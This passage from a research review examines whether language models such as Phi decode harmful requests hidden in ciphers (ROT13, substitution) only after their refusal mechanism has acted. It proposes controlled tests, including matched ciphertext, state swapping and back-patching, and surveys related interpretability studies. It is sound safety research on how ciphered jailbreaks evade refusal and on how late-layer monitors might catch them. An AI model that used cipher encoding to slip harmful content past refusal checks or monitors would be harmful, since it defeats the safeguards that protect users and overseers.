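Frank's best evidence that a model recovers harmful content too late is that the score in Phi's later layers rose above the score for harmless questions in plain English. But this kind of score can rise without the model decoding anything, so Zhang and colleagues' controls are relevant here too.

| Control | Did Frank report it for the late rise? |
|---|---|
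| Harmless prompts in plain text | Yes |
| Harmless prompts in the same cipher | No |
| Matching for length | No |
| A floor from a cipher the model cannot decode | No |
| Prompts left out when computing the direction | No |
| Accuracy of the model's decoding | No |

Frank did use a strict control for probes on plain-text political questions. Frank trained each probe on all but one topic and tested it on the remaining one. The probes were 91% to 100% accurate, while probes trained on arbitrary labels did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the models represent political sensitivity in readable text, but it doesn't show what a probe's score means under a cipher.

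Length is a more serious problem for the rise in Phi than for the study of guards, where the harmful and harmless prompts differed by about 12 characters. Frank's encoded prompts included the examples that taught the cipher, so they differed greatly in length and layout from the plain harmless ones.

The closest thing to a baseline for text the model cannot decode is a small pilot with Qwen, in which Base64 weakened the probe's score in a broadly similar way to the substitution cipher. If Qwen could not decode Base64, the score remaining under the cipher could also have arisen without decoding. But Frank did not report whether Qwen could decode either encoding. There is no similar comparison for Phi.

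Memorisation of individual prompts is probably a smaller problem. Frank's direction is a difference between averages over many prompts, so it is less able to memorise them individually than the probe Zhang and colleagues trained. In their study, memorisation also had a large effect only when the base model could read the encoding. If memorisation did contribute to the rise in Phi, that would suggest that Phi had recovered some of the requests' content, but not that it had represented them as harmful.

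## Which experiments could separate binding failure from formal processing?

Phi's detection score could rise late because the model has recovered a harmful request, or because it is only working through a symbol puzzle. An experiment can separate these explanations only if they predict different results, and it must also allow for *partial reconstruction*, in which the model recovers some of the words but not what the message asks for. From "jngre gur cynagf, abg gur jrrqf" ("water the plants, not the weeds"), a model might recover that the message is about water, plants and weeds, but not which of them to water. With a harmful message, it might recover only the dangerous topic, and the harm score could then rise even though no internal state represents a harmful request.

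The distinction matters for a monitor that reads a model's later layers. Such a monitor could catch a request that the model represents only in those layers. If the model represents only the topic, the monitor would also flag harmless messages on that topic, and if the model is only processing symbols, there would be no representation of the content to detect.

### What each explanation predicts

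The next table sets out seven tests. "Proposed" marks versions that we suggest and that, as far as we know, nobody has published.

| Test | Binding failure | Partial reconstruction | Formal processing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful and harmless messages in the same cipher | Harmful messages score higher in late layers | Harmful messages score higher if their topic words differ | Equal scores, or a gap due to form | Run on content guards; proposed for the late signal in Phi |
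| 2. The same comparison in ciphertext with no recoverable key | The gap disappears | The gap disappears | Any gap remains | Run on harmless tasks; proposed for harm |
| 3. Encoded messages that share their words but differ in intent | Late states differ by intent | Late states do not differ by intent | Late states do not differ by intent | Run in similar form in plain text; proposed for ciphers |
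| 4. Reading the specific topic from the late state | Topic readable | Topic readable | Topic not readable | Proposed |
| 5. Swapping late states between two encoded messages | The answer changes to match, but refusal does not | Only the topic of the answer changes | The answer does not change to match | Run in plain text; proposed for ciphers |
| 6. Copying the late state to earlier layers | The gate responds to harmful messages | The gate responds to the topic, or not at all | The gate does not respond to content | Run on plain-text questions; proposed for ciphers |
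| 7. Comparing the late score with decoding accuracy, message by message | The score rises as the model recovers the request | The score rises as the model recovers topic words | The score does not follow accuracy | Proposed |

No single test can establish a binding failure. Tests 1, 2, 4 and 7 can provide evidence that the model recovered something, but partial reconstruction can produce the same results. Test 3 addresses this problem, but it only measures what information the late state carries. Tests 5 and 6 change the model's computation, so they can show whether the model uses that information.

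### Readable and unreadable ciphertext

The first test would add harmless messages in the same cipher, which Frank's experiment lacked. The harmful and harmless messages would come with the same examples teaching the cipher, so a gap between their scores would reflect either their content or a surface difference such as length.

The second test repeats the comparison with ciphertext that the model cannot decode but that ideally looks exactly like the readable kind. For a cipher that the model learns from examples, we propose changing only the examples. In the readable condition, every example uses the same key as the message. In the unreadable condition, each example uses a different key, so the model has no consistent rule to learn. Because the encoded message is identical in both, its length and letter patterns cannot explain a difference between the conditions.

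This design would not work for ROT13, because models already know that cipher from training. A model might also work out the key from a long message, since in principle about thirty letters of English are enough to solve a simple substitution cipher without any examples. The researcher would therefore have to ask the model to decode the supposedly unreadable messages and confirm that it fails.

Fang and colleagues used the same logic when they compared consistent with inconsistent word replacement, and two details of their design would be useful here. They swapped words only with others of similar frequency, and they chose examples that contained the replaced words from the test question, so the model had a chance to learn the relevant part of the code. On Amazon reviews, the advantage of the consistent code was largest when they replaced about 40% to 60% of the vocabulary, and the task became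 very hard above 70%. A null result with fully encoded text might therefore mean only that the model could not learn the code from its examples.

Together, the two tests give four average scores, and the quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

D = (harmful, readable − harmless, readable) − (harmful, unreadable − harmless, unreadable)

The first bracket contains the effect of harmful content plus any effect of form. The second should contain only the effect of form, so subtracting it leaves the effect of the content. The next table uses invented scores to show how this works.

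| Invented case | Harmful, readable | Harmless, readable | Harmful, unreadable | Harmless, unreadable | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 24 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 39 | 38 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 39 | 14 | 0 |

In case A, the score is high only when the message is both harmful and readable. The result is (40 − 15) − (16 − 15) = 24, which favours reconstruction. In case B, every kind of ciphertext scores about 40, so the same calculation gives (40 − 38) − (39 − 38) = 1. This score reflects something about handling ciphertext, which favours formal processing.

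In case C, harmful messages score 25 points higher than harmless ones even when the model cannot read them, perhaps because the harmful messages are longer. A researcher who ran only the first test would see scores of 40 and 15 and mistake case C for case A. Frank's experiment measures only one of the four scores, the one for readable harmful ciphertext, which is 40 in all three cases.

Whether a D of 24 is convincing depends on how much D varies between messages. If its standard deviation across matched pairs were 50, 100 pairs would give a standard error of 5. A result of 24 would then be hard to attribute to chance, while a result of 1 would be indistinguishable from zero. The calculation also assumes that form has the same effect in both conditions. That could be wrong if, for example, a model that finds a consistent key processes long messages differently from one that finds none.

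The model could have recovered some of the content even if D is near zero. The content might lie along a different direction from the one that defines the score, have a form that no linear probe can read, or be represented at another token. It might also be easier to find in the outputs of individual components than in the residual stream, as He and colleagues found for plain-text conversations about chemical weapons. In three models, their probes on the MLP outputs scored between 6.6 and 12 percentage points higher than probes on the residual stream, on a version of AUC that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

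Searching more layers and tokens lowers the risk of missing a real signal but raises the risk of a false positive. Zhang and colleagues searched every layer at two token positions. To control for false positives, they shuffled the labels of the test prompts, repeated the whole search and recorded the best score. They did this many times and required the real result to beat these chance scores. A search for late harm signals in Phi would need the same control.

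### Topic and intent

A probe can more easily separate harmful from harmless messages using a feature of their form that correlates with harm, because it only has to tell two groups apart. A message's specific topic is harder to identify from such features. A researcher could encode harmless messages on 20 topics, such as gardening, astronomy and cooking, with the same range of lengths for each so that length alone would not reveal the topic. Identifying the topic takes up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, whereas separating two equal groups takes at most one. The researcher should train the probe to recognise the topics in plain English, then test it on encoded messages whose plain versions it has never seen, so that it cannot rely on enciphered spellings or memorised sentences.

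If a topic probe failed, the model might again still represent the topic in another form or at another position. An alternative is Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used it in *Hopping Too Late* to identify people and places in models' internal states, including some that the logit lens missed. But when Fang and colleagues tried both methods on their encoded reviews, only the logit lens worked. A successful description would also need careful interpretation, because the layers that process the copied state might do some of the decoding.

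Even a perfect topic reading would not distinguish binding failure from partial reconstruction. For that, the messages need the same words but different intents:

| Plain text | ROT13 |
|---|---|
| water the plants, not the weeds | jngre gur cynagf, abg gur jrrqf |
| water the weeds, not the plants | jngre gur jrrqf, abg gur cynagf |

Both messages contain the same letters and words, so neither length nor a list of recovered words can distinguish them. To tell them apart, a model has to represent how the words fit together. Researchers would have to vary the phrasing, because a probe could otherwise succeed by learning that one enciphered word comes before another. Such pairs are harder to write for harmful requests, but Schwarz's matched requests and Kwon's messages with identical endings show that researchers can get close in plain text.

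Some evidence suggests that plain-text scores depend on more than single words. Frank measured scores at layer 16 of Qwen for 17 prompts and found that the same keyword scored differently depending on the words around it. The set was small and exploratory and included no ciphertext. Frank and his colleagues also found that ordinary probes could still flag harmless prompts because of a few biological terms. They reduced this problem by averaging the eight highest-scoring 16-token stretches, so that one alarming word could not determine the result. A similar probe could make the test of intent less sensitive to isolated words that a model decodes correctly.

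If the late states did not differ by intent, the researcher would first have to test the probe on the same pairs in plain English. A probe that cannot separate them there is too weak for the test. If it separates them in English but not in cipher, partial reconstruction becomes more likely, though the model could still represent the intent elsewhere, perhaps only after it has started to write.

### Whether the signal follows decoding accuracy

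Phi could probably decode some of Frank's messages better than others, which offers another way to find out what the late signal means. A researcher could ask Phi to decode each message in a separate run, then compare its accuracy with that message's late harm score. If the signal reflects recovered content, the score should rise with decoding accuracy for harmful messages but not for harmless ones.

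The comparison needs harmless messages of similar length in the same cipher, because short messages with common words might be easier to decode and also have higher scores, whether or not they are harmful. To distinguish partial from complete reconstruction, the researcher could score the recovery of topic words separately from the recovery of the whole request.

Mixing easy and hard ciphers could create a misleading correlation, as mixing interventions did in one of Frank's plain-text results. Across 96 cases from several interventions on Phi, the change in an internal score correlated at 0.43 with whether the model refused. After Frank removed the average differences between interventions, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. Much of the apparent relationship came from differences between interventions, not between prompts within the same one.

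If the score did not follow accuracy, the separate decoding task might be the reason, because a model can decode a message by writing it out letter by letter even when it could not decode it silently before replying. The logit lens avoids this mismatch by measuring decoding inside the model. Fang and Marks applied it to the ROT13 words that their model was writing. Applying it instead to each encoded word in a prompt would give every message a score for silent decoding, though the score would still miss content that the lens cannot display.

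### A completed experiment without ciphers

None of the tests so far changes the model's state, so none can show that the model uses the content it has recovered. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) both read and changed models' states, and their experiment is a good template for work on ciphers. They gave language models lists of eight noun-action pairs in the style of "baker: sweep", followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. The pairs were new in every prompt, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

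In that paper, "binding" means linking items in a prompt, such as the baker with sweeping, not connecting recovered content to refusal. The prompts contained no encoded text. The paper is relevant here for its method of distinguishing a model that lacks information from one that has it but gives the wrong answer.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 publicly available models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe on a third of the prompts, chose the best layer on another third and reported results only for the rest. Two models made too few mistakes to include. In the other 14, the probe found the correct action in about 32% of the prompts that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed actions. The figure ranged from 8% to 65%, so the probe did not find the correct action for many of the wrong answers.

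They also checked whether the probe had learned only which actions appeared in the list or which came last. They kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns. If the probe's answer didn't depend on the question, it would be right one time in eight. It was right about half the time on average, so it was responding to the link between the noun and its action. The cipher test that uses the same words with different intents has the same purpose.

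The researchers then intervened in eight of the models, using six pairs and a longer interruption. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the model's state away from the typical state for its own answer and towards the typical state for the probe's answer, without using the correct answer to choose the direction. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, and in Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32% to 75%.

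In one control, pushing by the same amount in a random direction corrected only 2% to 18% of the wrong answers. In another, pushing towards the known correct answer corrected 18% to 100%. The lowest figure in the second control came from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The probe-guided push also did little in that model, but this is weak evidence that the information was missing, because even pushing towards the correct answer had little effect there.

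The experiment doesn't fully explain why the models failed. The probe is an outside tool, and pushing a state towards "sweep" may simply make the word "sweep" more likely. The result shows that the states contained usable information about the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model's own later layers could have extracted it. In a separate replication with a fixed layer, the probe-guided push corrected at most 19% of wrong answers in four models from outside the Pythia family. When a later instruction changed one of the pairs, the probe's accuracy on wrong answers was much closer to chance.

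### Swapping late states between messages

A swap needs no outside probe, because both states come from the model itself. Suppose a model answers "jung pbybhe vf tenff" ("what colour is grass") with "green" and "jung pbybhe vf fabj" ("what colour is snow") with "white". The researcher saves a late state from the snow run and inserts it in the grass run. If the answer changes to "white", the state carried information that the model uses to answer. Neither colour appears in the messages, so the model cannot produce the answers by decoding alone.

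The layer and token of the swap determine what the result means. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains this for stories about how people are related. Swapping the state of the changed word at the start of the model always transfers the answer, because it amounts to changing the prompt. Swapping the state of the last token at the final layer also always transfers the answer, because that state already determines the next word. The useful swaps are between these extremes. The study kept only stories in which the changed word altered the model's answer, since a swap shows nothing if the model gives the same answer to both versions.

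A state that contains only the letters "fabj" could also change the answer from "green" to "white" if later layers decode the letters. To rule this out, we propose taking the snow message from a run with a different cipher. If the inserted state still contains only enciphered letters, the receiving run would apply the wrong key to them and should not arrive at "snow". If the answer becomes "white" anyway, the state probably carried the decoded word in a form common to both ciphers.

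To demonstrate a binding failure, researchers would also have to measure refusal. They could do this without encoding harmful requests by using a model trained to refuse questions about snow but answer questions about grass. If the swapped state changed the answer from green to white without triggering a refusal, the model would be using the content to answer the question but not to decide whether to refuse it. The model would also have to refuse the snow question in plain English, or the missing refusal would not be evidence of a binding failure. This version would test a learned refusal rule rather than a representation of harm.

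If swapping a model's internal states has no effect, the relevant information may still be in other layers or tokens. *Represented but misread* swapped states between two versions of a model that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Testing only two layers could miss a contribution confined to other layers, so some of the swaps were repeated at 12 layers. In the lower layers, the information was spread over many tokens, and swapping all of them at once had the clearest effect. A cipher may spread a word over even more tokens, so swapping only the last one could easily miss it.

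### Copying the late state to earlier layers

If the binding-failure explanation is right, Phi recovers the content after the gate has acted, so the gate should respond when given the state from a later layer. *Back-patching* could test this. The researcher records the state at a late layer during the encoded run, then runs the same prompt again and inserts that state at an earlier layer. Frank's rescue test instead used the gate's state from the plain-text request.

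Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to study questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A model first has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They chose questions for which a model knew both facts but failed to combine them. In six models, back-patching produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of these questions. This suggests that the models sometimes identified the first person only after the layers that could have found the second.

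These figures are an upper limit on what back-patching could do in practice, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of fixing an answer by accident, about 39% of the questions would appear fixed. The real chances are unknown and not independent, but a search over this many pairs needs a baseline for accidental fixes.

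*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes one such experiment. Each prompt included an ambiguous word, such as "bank" after a sentence about holding a fishing rod, and a question about its meaning. Adding unrelated sentences made the models more likely to choose the wrong meaning. The researchers suspected that the models were using the internal state at "bank" to process the question before the earlier sentence had settled the word's meaning. Back-patching that state improved accuracy on all three datasets, while repeated attempts with random noise helped very little.

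A frozen version of back-patching tested whether the method helped only because it gave the model extra layers of computation. This version inserted the late state at every layer between the earlier layer and the one it came from, so the model could not process it further. The results were similar to those of ordinary back-patching, which supports the explanation that timing was the problem.

For Phi, the researcher could copy states from layer 24, where the late rise begins, to the input of layer 13, where the gate acts. The copies should include the encoded message as well as the last token, because the gate can read from both. The researcher would then directly measure whether the gate's state moves towards its state on plain harmful requests. Under binding failure, late states from harmful messages should cause this change, but those from harmless messages in the same cipher should not.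 If both had the same effect, the gate would be reacting to the format of late states.

The gate and the reply need to be measured separately because one head has little control over refusal. When Frank intervened on Phi's gate alone during harmful plain-text requests, human raters still counted 32 of 33 replies as refusals. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced this to 8 of 33. The gate might therefore respond to back-patching even if the reply doesn't change.

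The gate might fail to respond because it cannot read a late state, even one that contains the right content. *Same Task, Different Circuits (2025)* used back-patching in models that handle images and text, and found that repeating it usually reduced accuracy. The paper attributed this to states becoming increasingly unlike those the receiving layers had learned to process. Back-patching late states from harmful requests in plain English would test for this problem. If the gate doesn't respond to those either, its failure to respond to ciphertext is not evidence about what Phi recovered.

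The signal could also bypass the gate. In Qwen, Frank found that swapping the states of the strongest MLP layers changed the internal detection score by 5.2 to 8.7 on average, compared with about 2 for the gate. A test of attention heads alone could miss a route through these layers.

### When every test comes out negative

Formal processing is hard to establish because it mostly predicts null results, which weak tests also produce. Repeating the tests on a copy of the model that has learned the cipher, as He and colleagues did with their harm probe, could help distinguish the two explanations. If all seven tests gave null results in the original Phi but positive results in a trained copy given the same ciphertext, the original would be much more likely to have lacked the content. Some doubt would remain, because training might have moved the content to a place where the tests could detect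 it.

If a model's processing is purely formal, so that it only converts symbols, it should decode "cynagf" and a random string of the same length equally well, because it applies the same rule to both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower accuracy on the noisy texts in *CipherBank* suggests that it was not relying on the letters alone. A quick test could compare how well Phi decodes sentences and random strings. If Phi decoded sentences much better, it would have to be using some knowledge of English, though perhaps only of which words tend to occur together. If it decoded both equally well, formal processing would become more plausible, but Phi could still represent the meaning of a sentence after converting its letters.
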